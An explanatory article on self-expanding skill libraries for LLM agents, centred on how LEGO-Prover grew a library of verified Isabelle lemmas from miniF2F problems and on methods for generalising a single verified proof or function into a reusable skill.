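# Self-expanding skill libraries for LLM agents: turning verified solutions into reusable tools

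## What is a skill library, and when does it grow by itself?

A skill library is a collection of reusable procedures that an AI agent keeps outside its language model and searches when it starts a new task. The entries may be short programs, proved mathematical lemmas or written instructions. In many systems people write them, while in others the agent saves its own solutions that passed a check. A few systems also rewrite the saved solutions into more general ones, so the library keeps growing even without new problems. *LEGO-Prover* (2023), a theorem-proving system, established this approach.

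### Agents and skills

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that lets such a model act, usually through tools like a search engine or a code interpreter. The software developer Simon Willison says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, write one turn of the loop as o(t) → r(t) → a(t) → o(t+1). The agent receives an observation o, the model reasons about it (r), and the agent takes an action a, which leads to the next observation. For a programming agent, the observation might be an error message and the action an edit to a file.

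By default, an agent keeps nothing it learned from a task. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change, and the text it is working from, its context window, disappears when the task ends. An agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times therefore has to work out the fix again the next time. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in *SoK* to explain why agents need skills.

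They define a skill as a tuple of four parts, S = (C, π, T, R):

- C, the applicability condition, takes the current observation and goal and returns yes or no: does this skill fit here?
- π, the policy, is the procedure itself. At each step it picks an action or calls another skill.
- T, the termination condition, settles when the skill has finished, whether it succeeded or failed.
- R, the interface, gives the name, the inputs and the outputs, so that an agent or another skill can call it.

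The first three parts come from an older idea in reinforcement learning, the "option", which is a stretch of behaviour with a rule for starting and a rule for stopping. Jiang and colleagues add the interface, because an LLM agent has to call its skills by name.

Someone might ask an agent for the straight-line distance between a delivery robot at (1, 2) and a charging station at (4, 6). The coordinates differ by 3 and 4, so the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. After answering, the agent could save the method as a function, `distance_2d(x1, y1, x2, y2)`, which returns √((x2 − x1)² + (y2 − y1)²). The applicability condition of this skill is that the task gives two points in the plane and asks for the straight-line distance between them. The policy is the formula. The skill terminates when it returns a number, or an error if an input is missing. Termination is trivial for a formula, but it matters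 for a skill like "repair a failing program", where the agent repeats a cycle of edits and tests and needs to know when to give up.

Tools, plans and episodic memories resemble skills but differ from them. A tool, such as a calculator, performs one operation and includes no guidance on when to use it. A plan ("subtract the coordinates, square, add, take the root") may contain the right steps, but the agent makes it for the robot and discards it afterwards. Episodic memory, a record of past events, stores the fact that the robot was 5 units from its charger, which doesn't help with a different robot.

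The distinction between tool and skill is the least clear of these. Zhou and colleagues say that a tool exposes an operation, while a skill also covers when and how to use it. By that definition, `distance_2d` could be either. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, instead classifies a function by its history. The same Python function is a tool if an outsider supplied it ready-made, and a skill if the agent proposed it, checked it and may later revise it. Li's test is more useful for libraries that change because it does not depend on how complicated the function is.

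Agent Skills, an open standard that Anthropic first developed, is a common format for written skills. Each skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which must include a name, a description and instructions. The folder may also include scripts and reference documents.

### How an agent finds a stored skill

Li defines a skill library as a collection of skills and a mechanism for retrieving or combining them. Retrieval means finding the stored skills that seem relevant to the task, and it depends on what the agent saved with the code. In the small libraries that *Skill Following* (2026) uses in its experiments, each entry has a name, a description, a signature (the inputs and outputs), the conditions for applying it, code and self-tests. For `distance_2d`, the description might be "straight-line distance between two points in the plane", and a self-test might check that (0, 0) and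 (3, 4) are 5 apart.

Now suppose the second task is to find which of two hospitals, at (5, 5) and (8, 1), is nearer in a straight line to an ambulance at (2, 1). The simplest way to bring in the stored function would be to paste the whole library into the prompt, which works while the library is small. But *SkillDAG* (2026) and *SE-GoS* (2026) both point out that token use grows in proportion to the number of entries, and that models overlook what they need in an overcrowded prompt.

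So most systems select, and the usual method relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The agent's software computes a vector for each skill when it stores the skill and another for each task when the task arrives. It then compares them, typically by the cosine of the angle between them:

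cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose, with made-up vectors of only two numbers, that the hospital question becomes (3, 4), the description of `distance_2d` becomes (4, 3), and the description of a date-sorting skill becomes (4, −3). The question scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 with `distance_2d` and (12 − 12)/25 = 0 with the date sorter. The software returns `distance_2d`, even though the question doesn't contain the word "distance".

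Real vectors are much longer. *Search2Skill* (2026) uses 1,024 numbers per text and compares the task with each skill's description (weight 0.7) and the question the skill came from (weight 0.3). It keeps the three best matches and drops any that score below 0.50. *Skill Following* instead uses a keyword method called BM25, which ranks entries by the words they share with the query. Keyword search takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it could well miss a match between "nearer" and "distance".

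Both methods measure how closely a skill's description resembles the task, not whether the task needs the skill. If the hospital coordinates were in an unusual map file, the agent would also need a skill for reading that file, and that skill's description might look nothing like a question about ambulances. *SkillDAG* identifies this as a persistent weakness of similarity search in large libraries: it leaves out skills the task requires and returns several that do the same job.

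Once the agent finds a matching skill, it loads and uses it. Many systems load skills in two stages to save space. In the Agent Skills format, for example, the agent starts with only names and descriptions, and reads a skill's full instructions when a task fits it. How the agent uses a skill depends on its form. If the skill is a function, the agent calls it. For example, `distance_2d(2, 1, 5, 5)` returns 5 and `distance_2d(2, 1, 8, 1)` returns 6, so the first hospital is nearer. If the skill is a lemma, the agent cites it or copies it into a new proof. Written instructions go into the prompt, and the model follows them as best it can.

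### Verifiers and proof checkers

A mistake in a stored skill can spoil every later task that retrieves it, not just a single answer, so systems that write their own skills usually check each one before adding it to the library. The verifier, which decides whether a skill is correct, can be a set of tests, a simulator in which the agent tries the skill, another language model acting as judge, or a proof checker.

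Tests are easy to write, but incorrect code can pass them. If the agent had mistakenly stored |x2 − x1| + |y2 − y1|, the distance along a square grid, the self-test above would have caught the error because the formula gives 7 instead of 5 for (0, 0) and (3, 4). A test with (0, 0) and (0, 4) would have missed it because both formulas give 4.

If a skill is a mathematical statement with a proof, a proof checker can verify it for all cases at once. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people rarely do it by hand. They use a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, which provides a formal language for writing mathematical statements and tools for proving them. To store the lemma that the distance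 from p to q equals the distance from q to p, an agent would have to write the statement and a proof, here that (x2 − x1)² = (x1 − x2)² and likewise for y. The checker then accepts or rejects the whole proof.

In Lean, a small trusted component called the kernel checks every proof. Like any software, kernels can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, which strengthened the case for running each important proof through several independent checkers. Lean and Isabelle also have a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, so a careful system has to reject any lemma that relies on it.

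The method scales to very large proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. As part of the verification, the communities put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement.

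They did so because a checker such as Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a one-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

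A false statement cannot get into a library, since nobody can prove it. A true statement that is weaker than its label is a worse problem, because it would pass every proof checker. For example, a lemma filed as "distance is symmetric" might cover only points on the horizontal axis. Similar gaps are common in practice. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

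Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, is close to a skill library. Hales puts it at nearly 300,000 theorems, and anyone writing a new proof can cite one of them instead of proving it again. It has grown because more than 700 people have contributed to it.

### Where new skills come from

Li calls a library static if its contents stay as written, and dynamic if they change as the agent gathers evidence. Not every dynamic library grows by itself. If an agent receives new tasks from its users every day and saves each solution, its library is dynamic, but the users drive the growth. Whether a library grows by itself depends on what prompted each new skill.

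| Source of the skill | What prompts it | The distance example |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied problem | A person or a benchmark gives the agent a problem | The question about the robot leads to `distance_2d` |
| Sub-problem | The agent needs an intermediate result while working on a supplied problem | To find a triangle's area from its corners, the agent first needs a formula for area from three side lengths |
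| Invented task | The agent sets itself an exercise | The agent decides to practise finding the closest pair among ten points |
| Rewriting | The agent starts from a skill it already has, the seed | The agent rewrites `distance_2d` so that it accepts points with any number of coordinates |

A library grows *without new external problems* when the set of supplied problems stays fixed and new skills still enter. These skills can come from sub-problems, invented tasks or rewritings. LEGO-Prover used both sub-problems and rewritings to produce over 20,000 skills from a fixed set of 488 competition problems, while the agent in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) invented its own tasks in the video game Minecraft.

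These sources differ in how much outside input they need. Sub-problems arise only while the agent is working on problems it was given, so they will probably stop appearing once it has solved everything it can. In principle, a rewriting needs only a seed, although LEGO-Prover also shows the model some unsolved problems to suggest which generalisations would be useful. An invented task needs a setting in which the agent can try it.

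Even with a fixed set of problems, the system takes in information from outside. The verifier returns a new verdict on every attempt, a game world responds to the agent's actions, and the model already has knowledge from training. When an agent extends `distance_2d` to any number of coordinates, for example, the general formula probably appeared many times in its training data. The rewrite moves that knowledge into the library in a checked form, so not every such entry should be counted as a discovery.

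A three-dimensional distance function looks the same whether a user asked for it or the agent derived it from the plane version, so only a log of how a skill arose can show its source. The categories in the literature do not help much. Zhou and colleagues sort skills by the material they come from: human experts, the agent's past runs, the requirements of the current task, or existing documents and code. But a skill drawn from past runs might have come from a user's problem or from an exercise the agent set itself.

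### Growing a library and training a model

Training adjusts the model's weights, whereas a skill library grows when the agent's software adds or changes entries in a store outside the model. In *Selm* (2026), the model stays frozen, and all experience goes into the library through five operations: add a skill, edit it, vote it up, vote it down or delete it. Voyager also built its library without training its model, GPT-4, whose weights Voyager's developers could not change.

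Some systems train the model and expand the skill library at the same time. In *Skill-V* (2026), reinforcement learning updates a model with 7 billion weights while a second language model proposes new skills. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the library gained 150 entries over 150 training steps and ended with 205. If the agent's score rises during such a run, the improvement could come from the larger library or the better-trained model, and a further experiment is needed to separate the two effects.

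Researchers also use the word "skill" for abilities that training puts into a model's weights. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, contrasts these with skills stored as retrievable code, and finds that within this family of systems only the code skills improve themselves without further training. Someone maintaining the agent can also open `distance_2d`, read it, correct it, delete it or give it to an agent built on a different model. With a skill in the weights, as Li notes, they can only probe the model's behaviour from outside, and must retrain the model to change the skill.

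## How did LEGO-Prover grow a library out of its own solutions?

LEGO-Prover stores its skills as lemmas written for the proof assistant Isabelle. Researchers at Sun Yat-sen University, Huawei and several other institutions built it in 2023. Earlier LLM provers handled each theorem separately and wrote its proof as one long block, so when two problems depended on the same fact, the model had to prove it twice. LEGO-Prover instead builds proofs out of small lemmas and keeps every lemma that Isabelle accepts. It runs two programs side by side: a prover, which attempts the problems and saves the lemmas it proves along the way, and an evolver, which makes more lemmas from the saved ones and from requests. Both call the same model, GPT-3.5, whose weights never change.

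### The problems and the three stores

The problems come from miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 mathematics problems that range in difficulty from school algebra and number theory exercises to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The benchmark is split into a validation set and a test set of 244 problems each. Researchers normally tune a system on the validation set and report its score on the test set, but LEGO-Prover's developers treated the two sets alike because they trained no model. Each problem comes with an English statement, a formal statement, and a human-written English proof. LEGO-Prover has to produce a formal proof that Isabelle accepts.

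The library has three stores, and the software searches each of them by embedding similarity:

- The lemma store holds proved lemmas together with their proofs. These are the skills. It starts empty.
- The request store holds requests, the lemmas that the model has stated as useful but has not yet proved. It also starts empty.
- The problem store holds the formal statements of the benchmark problems, without proofs. It is full from the start.

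### How the prover turns an English proof into lemmas

Each attempt begins with a proof in English. In one version of the experiment, this was the human-written proof. In the other, GPT-4 wrote up to 20 proofs per problem beforehand, and the software picked one at random for each attempt.

The next step is decomposition. The model rewrites the English proof as numbered steps that follow the structure of an Isabelle proof more closely, and it adds its requests. In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to show that for real numbers a ≥ b > 1,

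ln(a/b)/ln a + ln(b/a)/ln b ≤ 0

With x = ln a and y = ln b, the left side is (x − y)/x + (y − x)/y, which equals 2 − (x/y + y/x), so it is enough to prove that x/y + y/x ≥ 2. The decomposition includes requests for that inequality for positive numbers and for the more basic x² + y² ≥ 2xy. Substituting √(x/y) for x and √(y/x) for y in the basic inequality gives the other one.

The software searches the lemma store using both the requests and the formal statement of the problem. The requests help because the model has already worked out what the proof needs, which similarity search can't do. A question about logarithms looks nothing like x² + y² ≥ 2xy, so a search with the problem statement alone could easily miss that lemma, whereas the request is nearly identical to it.

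In the last stage, formalisation, the model receives the numbered steps, the formal statement and the retrieved lemmas (six on the validation half, four on the test half). It writes a complete Isabelle file, which may contain new lemmas as well as the main theorem. The prompt encourages it to make the lemmas as general as possible. Isabelle then checks the file. If a proof step fails, the software tries 11 standard proof methods and Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes the step to automatic provers.

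Every lemma that Isabelle accepts goes into the lemma store. If a lemma fails, the software discards the faulty proof and saves the statement as a request. According to the published pseudocode, this happens whether or not the main theorem is proved, so even a failed attempt can add to the library.

### How the evolver adds more

The prover alone would have built a small library of narrow lemmas, and many of the lemmas it requested were narrow too. In another of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the least value of (xy − 1)² + (x + y)², which is 1. The model requested three lemmas: that a² ≥ 0 for every real a, that the expression expands in a certain way, and that it equals 1 when x and y are both 0. The first could help in many proofs, but the other two are useful only in this problem.

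The evolver runs until the prover finishes, and in each round it picks one of two jobs at random. One job is to rewrite a seed, which is the lemma the evolver has chosen least often so far. The evolver draws one of four directions for the rewrite (parameterisation, dimension extension, complexity scaling or concept extraction) and retrieves four reference statements that resemble the seed. The model then writes a new lemma with a proof. The new lemma enters the store with a selection count of zero, so the evolver soon picks it as a seed, and a single lemma can acquire a tree of descendants over a run.

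The evolver's other job is to solve requests. It takes the request it has tried least often, retrieves three stored lemmas as examples and has the model write a proof. Some requests are false, and no algorithm can recognise every false statement in advance. False requests never enter the lemma store, but each attempt to prove one still uses computation.

A requested lemma can also be true but useless for solving the problem. The paper shows the tree of lemmas that grew from a 1988 Olympiad problem, which is to prove that if ab + 1 divides a² + b², the quotient is a perfect square. The model requested a lemma that starts from a² + b² = k(ab + 1) and concludes that k = (a² + b²)/(ab + 1). This only rearranges the equation and doesn't help with the hard part, proving that k is a perfect square. The evolver still proved the lemma and derived others from it, including the rule for division with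 remainder. Isabelle can verify that each lemma is correct, but not that it helps solve the original problem.

Most of what the evolver produced never reached the library. Isabelle accepted 24.1% of its proofs. A filter then removed trivial lemmas and near-copies, leaving 9.1% of the original proofs.

### The loop with its settings

The following pseudocode condenses the three algorithms in *LEGO-Prover* and adds the settings from its appendix.

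```
SET-UP
 1  lemma store   <- empty
 2  request store <- empty
 3  problem store <- formal statements of the problems
 4  queue <- all problems, in up to 100 rounds
 5  run provers and evolvers in parallel, in the ratio 3 to 8

PROVER: repeat until the queue is empty
 6  take the next unsolved problem
 7  take an English proof of it (human-written or by GPT-4)
 8  model: rewrite the proof as steps and state requests
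 9  add the requests to the request store
10  retrieve 6 lemmas (validation half) or 4 (test half)
11  model: write a full Isabelle file
12  Isabelle: check the file
13  add proved lemmas to the lemma store, with count 0
14  add the statements of failed lemmas to the request store

EVOLVER: repeat until the provers have finished
15  choose at random: rewrite a seed (16-19)
    or solve a request (20-22)
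16  seed <- lemma with the lowest count; raise its count by 1
17  direction <- one of the four, at random
18  retrieve 4 reference statements close to the seed,
    from the problem store and the request store
19  model: rewrite the seed in that direction; go to 23
20  request <- request with the lowest count; raise it by 1
21  retrieve 3 lemmas close to the request, as examples
22  model: prove the request
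23  Isabelle: check the new lemma
24  if it passes and is not a near-copy,
    add it to the lemma store, with count 0
```

Because of the rounds in line 4, the prover tries every unsolved problem once before it returns to any of them, which gives the evolver time to add lemmas between two attempts at the same problem. A run on one half of the benchmark used an average of 131 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for the prover and 117 million for the evolver. The developers estimated that one experiment cost about $600.

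### Results on miniF2F

LEGO-Prover solved 57.0% of the validation half and 50.0% of the test half. The best earlier system for Isabelle, Subgoal-Learning, had solved 48.0% and 45.5%.

| System | Validation half | Test half |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, Sketch, and Prove (2022) | 42.6% | 39.3% |
| Subgoal-Learning (2023) | 48.0% | 45.5% |
| LEGO-Prover, with GPT-4's English proofs | 52.0% | 45.5% |
| LEGO-Prover, with human English proofs | 55.3% | 50.0% |
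| LEGO-Prover, both runs combined | 57.0% | 50.0% |

The 57.0% figure counts a problem as solved if either run solved it, so it reflects up to 200 attempts per problem. A single run reached at most 55.3%. When given English proofs written by GPT-4, LEGO-Prover did no better than Subgoal-Learning on the test half.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the library, because the systems differ in other ways too. To test the library's effect, the developers also ran the prover on the validation half without using the requests, retrieving lemmas or running the evolver. The first version of *LEGO-Prover* reports that after 50 attempts per problem, the prover solved 50.4% with the library and 47.1% without it, a difference of about 8 problems out of 244. The final version extends the test to 100 attempts, where the scores are 55.3% and 50.4%, a difference of about 12 problems. The developers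 took the widening gap as a sign that the prover improves as the library grows.

However, the run with the library also used nearly twice as many tokens. To correct for this, the developers extended the run without a library to 189 attempts, which brought its token use to about the same level. It reached 53.2%, cutting the library's lead to 2.1 percentage points, or five problems. If the evolver used its tokens evenly over the run, the same correction removes the lead at 50 attempts. Those 50 attempts used about as many tokens as 95 without the library, and the version without a library reached the same 50.4% by its hundredth attempt.

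A lead of five problems could also be chance, since each of these scores comes from a single run. Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (*Is This LLM Library Learning?*, 2026) ran LEGO-Prover three times with each of several newer models. On the full test half, the standard deviation between runs was 1.6 points with one model and 2.1 with another, about as large as the lead.

Even if the lead is real, the experiment can't show which part of the system produced it, because removing the library took away the requests, the solved requests and the rewritten lemmas together. LEGO-Prover popularized rewriting as a way to grow a library, but never tested the system with requests alone.

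Newer provers have surpassed LEGO-Prover's scores on miniF2F. Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Architect*, describe a Lean prover that solved 242 of the 244 test problems in one run per problem, and the other two after further attempts guided by English proofs. *MechMath* (2026) also reports a score of 242. In *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), a model with only 4 billion weights solved 86.1% within 32 attempts. Such scores are hard to rank, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, cautions that those it lists come from separate papers rather than a common rerun. Even so, miniF2F scores now hardly distinguish strong provers.

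Goedel-Architect also splits a theorem into lemmas and keeps those it has proved while it revises the rest of the plan. The only lemmas it shares across problems are those in Lean's human-written Mathlib, so a prover can evidently master this benchmark without a library that grows from problem to problem.

### Where the skills came from and which ones the proofs used

The library in *LEGO-Prover* contained 22,532 skills. About 2,400 (10.8%) came from the prover, about 8,600 (38.2%) were solved requests, and about 11,500 (51.1%) came from rewriting.

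The developers read the proofs of the 135 validation problems that LEGO-Prover had solved with human-written English proofs, and found that retrieved skills had helped in 24% of them. Their explanation for the low share is that many miniF2F problems are easy enough to need no lemma, while others need a trick that no other problem shares. If so, miniF2F is poorly suited to measuring the benefits of a library.

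When a skill did help, the model copied the lemma into the new proof in 51% of cases and wrote a new lemma modelled on it in the other 49%. For example, one problem asks for the product of (4k + 4)/(4k) for k from 1 to 501. LEGO-Prover retrieved a lemma about a different product, 4 · 8 · 12 · … · 4n = 4ⁿ · n!. This lemma doesn't directly help find the answer, but its proof uses induction on n. The model used the same method to prove that the product of (ak + a)/(ak) for k from 1 to n is n + 1, which gives 502 when n = 501.

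Of the skills that the model used directly, 71% were solved requests, 12% came from concept extraction, 12% from complexity scaling and 6% from parameterisation. The paper doesn't give the number of cases, but we can estimate it from the other figures. Of 135 problems, 24% is about 32, and 51% of those is 16 or 17. Seventeen is the smallest number that produces these shares after rounding, split as 12, 2, 2 and 1.

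| Origin | Share of the library | Share of direct uses | Cases (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover | 10.8% | none given | 0 |
| Solved requests | 38.2% | 71% | about 12 |
| Rewriting, all four directions | 51.1% | about 30% | about 5 |

This calculation leaves no cases for dimension extension. One or two proofs more or fewer would change every percentage noticeably, so the percentages can't establish which direction of rewriting works best. They do suggest that requests were a more productive source than rewriting, since they supplied a smaller part of the library but had more than twice as many direct uses. That would make sense, because a request starts from a gap in a particular proof, while a rewriting starts from an existing lemma.

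In the paper's own example of direct use, the skill is a lemma that x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2 for every positive x. The problem is to prove that 2 − √2 ≥ 2 − x − 1/(2x), which is the same inequality rearranged. A lemma this close to one problem is of little use for others, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found almost no lemma that was used in more than one solution, even in the original logs.

### How much the growth depended on the supplied problems

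During a run, the library grew without new external problems, but the existing problems guided its growth throughout. The requests came from attempts to solve those problems. The reference statements in line 18 of the pseudocode came from the problem store as well as the request store, and the evolver prompts the model to modify the seed "to aid in solving one or more of the problems provided".

It is unclear how tightly the problem statements steer the model. In a worked example in the prompt, the first reference problem is about the roots of a quadratic equation, but the rewritten lemma is about remainders. LEGO-Prover never tests the evolver with an empty problem store, which would have measured the statements' effect directly.

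Berlot-Attwell and colleagues came close to such a test by accident. They noticed that the released code loads every problem statement from the test half into the evolver's store, even when someone evaluates the system on only a few of those problems. When they used GPT-4o mini on a small subset and stopped the evolver from retrieving the additional statements, LEGO-Prover solved the subset's problems more slowly. One small trial with one model is weak evidence, but it suggests that problem statements help the evolver even when the system isn't being asked to solve those problems. Perhaps a larger pool gives the model more varied ideas for what to prove, though the trial didn't examine the reason.

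The problem store also affects what the scores mean. From the start of a run, the evolver could tailor lemmas to the problems used for scoring. It was given only their statements, so this did not reveal the answers. But the benchmark measured how well LEGO-Prover could prepare for a known list of problems, and a library built this way might help much less with a problem that appeared after the evolver had stopped.

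The human-written English proofs were a larger outside contribution. In its best single run, LEGO-Prover started every attempt from a person's complete solution and had to translate it into a form that Isabelle accepts. When GPT-4 wrote the English proofs instead, LEGO-Prover solved 111 test problems, down from 122.

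## How can one verified solution be turned into a more general skill?

When LEGO-Prover rewrites a seed lemma, the model receives the lemma and a one-sentence instruction that depends on the direction of the rewrite. The appendix of *LEGO-Prover* lists the four instructions, which leave a lot to the model. For parameterisation, it should replace any specific numbers with variables. For dimension extension, it should consider whether a result for a fixed number of dimensions also holds in more or fewer. For complexity scaling, it should try simpler and more complicated versions of the problem. For concept extraction, it should find the ideas, methods or theorems that were crucial to solving the problem.

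### One inequality in four directions

One lemma that LEGO-Prover reused, x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2 for every positive x, makes a good seed because its proof is so short. A square is never negative, so

(√x − √(1/(2x)))² ≥ 0

The left side expands to x + 1/(2x) − 2 · √x · √(1/(2x)). The x cancels in the last term, which leaves 2 · √(1/2) = √2. Adding √2 to both sides gives the lemma.

Parameterisation turns the fixed number 1/2 into a variable a, which can be any number from 0 upwards:

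x + a/x ≥ 2√a

The same proof works with √(a/x) in place of √(1/(2x)). Setting a = 1/2 recovers the seed, and setting a = 9 gives a new inequality, x + 9/x ≥ 6.

This is easy to get wrong because the √2 on the right also depends on the number in the denominator. Replacing both 2s with b gives x + 1/(bx) ≥ √b, which is false for b = 4 and x = 1/2 because the left side is 1 and the right side is 2.

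For dimension extension, the quantity to vary is the number of terms in the sum. The seed adds two positive numbers, x and 1/(2x), whose product is always 1/2. The corresponding statement for n numbers x₁, …, xₙ, none of them negative, is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means:

(x₁ + … + xₙ)/n ≥ (x₁ · … · xₙ)^(1/n)

In words, the ordinary average is at least the nth root of the product. With n = 2, x₁ = x and x₂ = 1/(2x), the left side is half of x + 1/(2x) and the right side is √(1/2), so doubling both sides gives the seed.

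The seed's proof doesn't extend this far, because squaring a difference compares only two numbers, but the two-number result can be reused. For four positive numbers a, b, c and d, it shows that (a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab) and (c + d)/2 ≥ √(cd). Applying it again to the two roots shows that the average of all four numbers is at least the fourth root of abcd. For three positive numbers a, b and c with average m, we can add m as a fourth number. The average is still m, so m⁴ ≥ abcm, and m³ ≥ abc. Repeatedly doubling the number of terms, then removing terms one at a time in this way, proves the inequality for every n.

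Concept extraction starts from the idea behind the seed's proof, that a squared difference is never negative. As a lemma of its own, this becomes

u² + v² ≥ 2uv

for all real numbers u and v. The substitution u = √x, v = √(1/(2x)) returns the seed. The parameterised lemma follows too, with v = √(a/x).

Complexity scaling could lead to the claim that x + 1/(2x) ≥ 3/2 for every x ≥ 1. This is true because the difference between the two sides is (2x − 1)(x − 1)/(2x), which is never negative in that range. The new lemma is a variant of the seed rather than a generalisation, because neither implies the other. The seed guarantees only √2, or about 1.41, so it doesn't imply the higher bound. The new lemma doesn't imply the seed because it leaves out every x between 0 and 1. Its bound fails at x = 1/√2, where x + 1/(2x) is exactly √2.

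| Direction | New skill | Substitution that gives back the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Parameterisation | x + a/x ≥ 2√a, for x > 0 and a ≥ 0 | a = 1/2 |
| Dimension extension | The average of n non-negative numbers is at least the nth root of their product | n = 2, x₁ = x, x₂ = 1/(2x) |
| Concept extraction | u² + v² ≥ 2uv, for all real u and v | u = √x, v = √(1/(2x)) |
| Complexity scaling | x + 1/(2x) ≥ 3/2, for x ≥ 1 | None |

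Trying to recover the seed from a rewritten statement is an easy way to test whether the rewrite generalises it, although this can't show that the new statement is true. LEGO-Prover has no such test, so its library mixes generalisations with variants.

### The same rewrites in code

The function `distance_2d` from the robot example works only in the plane. Dimension extension gives a version for points with any number of coordinates:

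```python
from math import sqrt

def distance_2d(x1, y1, x2, y2):
    return sqrt((x2 - x1)**2 + (y2 - y1)**2)

def distance(p, q):
    if len(p) != len(q):
        raise ValueError("different numbers of coordinates")
    return sqrt(sum((b - a)**2 for a, b in zip(p, q)))
```

The call `distance((2, 1), (5, 5))` returns 5, as `distance_2d(2, 1, 5, 5)` did. The new function also accepts (0, 0, 0) and (3, 4, 12), which are 13 apart.

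The general version must check that both points have the same number of coordinates. `distance_2d` didn't need this check because it takes exactly four numbers. The new function pairs the coordinates with Python's `zip`, which stops at the end of the shorter list without raising an error. Without the check, the distance from (0, 0) to (3, 4, 12) would be 5.

Parameterisation could replace the exponent 2 in `distance_2d` with a variable r. The square root then has to become an rth root, and the differences need absolute values, which squaring had made unnecessary. Setting r = 2 gives the straight-line distance, and r = 1 gives the distance along a square grid. Concept extraction might produce a function for the length of a vector, which gives the distance when applied to the difference between the two points. Complexity scaling might change the task to finding the distance between two towns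 along the Earth's curved surface, which requires a different formula.

Agents make similar changes to the code they save. *Learning and Reusing Policy Decompositions for Hierarchical Generalized Planning with LLM Agents* (Sohrabi, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates simulated phone apps. It can merge the functions `login_to_phone` and `login_to_venmo` into `login_to_app`, which takes the app as an input. The system reruns the original tasks with the general function before adding it to the library, which is a practical version of recovering the seed.

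### Why one solution can be enough

An agent can generalize from a single example by using its proof. If the agent had only the statement x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2, it couldn't tell whether 1/2 could vary. The proof uses 1/2 only when multiplying the two roots, and that step works for any other non-negative number. The proof also takes the square root of x and divides by x, so x has to stay positive.

The idea is much older than language models. In the early 1970s, a program called STRIPS at the Stanford Research Institute made plans for a robot. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) added a process that replaced the constants in a finished plan with parameters. STRIPS could then use the generalised plan, or part of it, as a single action when solving a later problem.

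Suppose the robot drives from room R1 to room R2 and pushes a box from there back into R1. The plan requires a door between the rooms, but the box doesn't have to end up where the robot started. A good generalisation therefore uses separate parameters for the robot's starting room and the box's destination. Replacing R1 with the same variable everywhere would still produce a correct plan, but would needlessly limit it to pushing the box into the room where the robot started.

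*Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) proposed a domain-independent version of the idea. The method needs one example of a concept and a set of rules about the domain. The program uses the rules to prove that the example belongs to the concept, then works out the general conditions under which the same proof would hold.

The explanation for why a red box rests safely on a table might be that the box weighs less than the table can bear, and that its weight is its volume times its density. This explanation doesn't involve colour, so the learned rule covers boxes of any colour, and of any volume and density whose product is small enough.

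This rule already followed from what the program had been using, so it makes the program faster but adds no new knowledge. Next time, the program can check the volume and density without building the explanation again. If one of the domain rules is wrong, the learned rule can be wrong too.

In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), language models write a general plan and a proof of its completeness, both in Lean. The model writes the general plan directly, so there is no finished solution to generalise.

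### Algorithms that generalise a Lean proof

A Lean proof records its steps in enough detail for a program to generalise it without a language model. *Automatically Generalizing Proofs and Statements* (Gandhi, Tadipatri and Gowers, 2025) presents an algorithm that takes a theorem, its proof and a constant to generalise.

The simplest example is the theorem that √17 is irrational. If √17 were a fraction a/b in lowest terms, then a² = 17b², so 17 would divide a². Because 17 is prime, it would also divide a. Writing a = 17c gives b² = 17c², so 17 would divide b as well, and the fraction would not be in lowest terms. This argument uses no property of 17 except that it is prime. The algorithm returns the theorem that √p is irrational for every prime p, and a proof of it.

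An earlier algorithm by Olivier Pons, from 2000, could already do this, but it replaced every occurrence of the constant with the same variable. From a proof that √17 + 17 is irrational, it would conclude that √p + p is irrational for every prime p. The newer algorithm finds that the two 17s have different roles and returns a stronger result: √p + n is irrational for every prime p and every natural number n. It works in roughly these steps:

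1. Replace each occurrence of the constant in the proof with a separate placeholder.
2. Where the proof relies on a fact about the constant, such as "17 is prime", turn that fact into an assumption about the placeholder.
3. Find other constants that no longer fit, and replace them with placeholders too.
4. Run Lean's type checker, which shows which placeholders have to be equal for the proof to work.
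5. Turn the remaining placeholders into variables and assumptions, and derive the statement that the new proof establishes.

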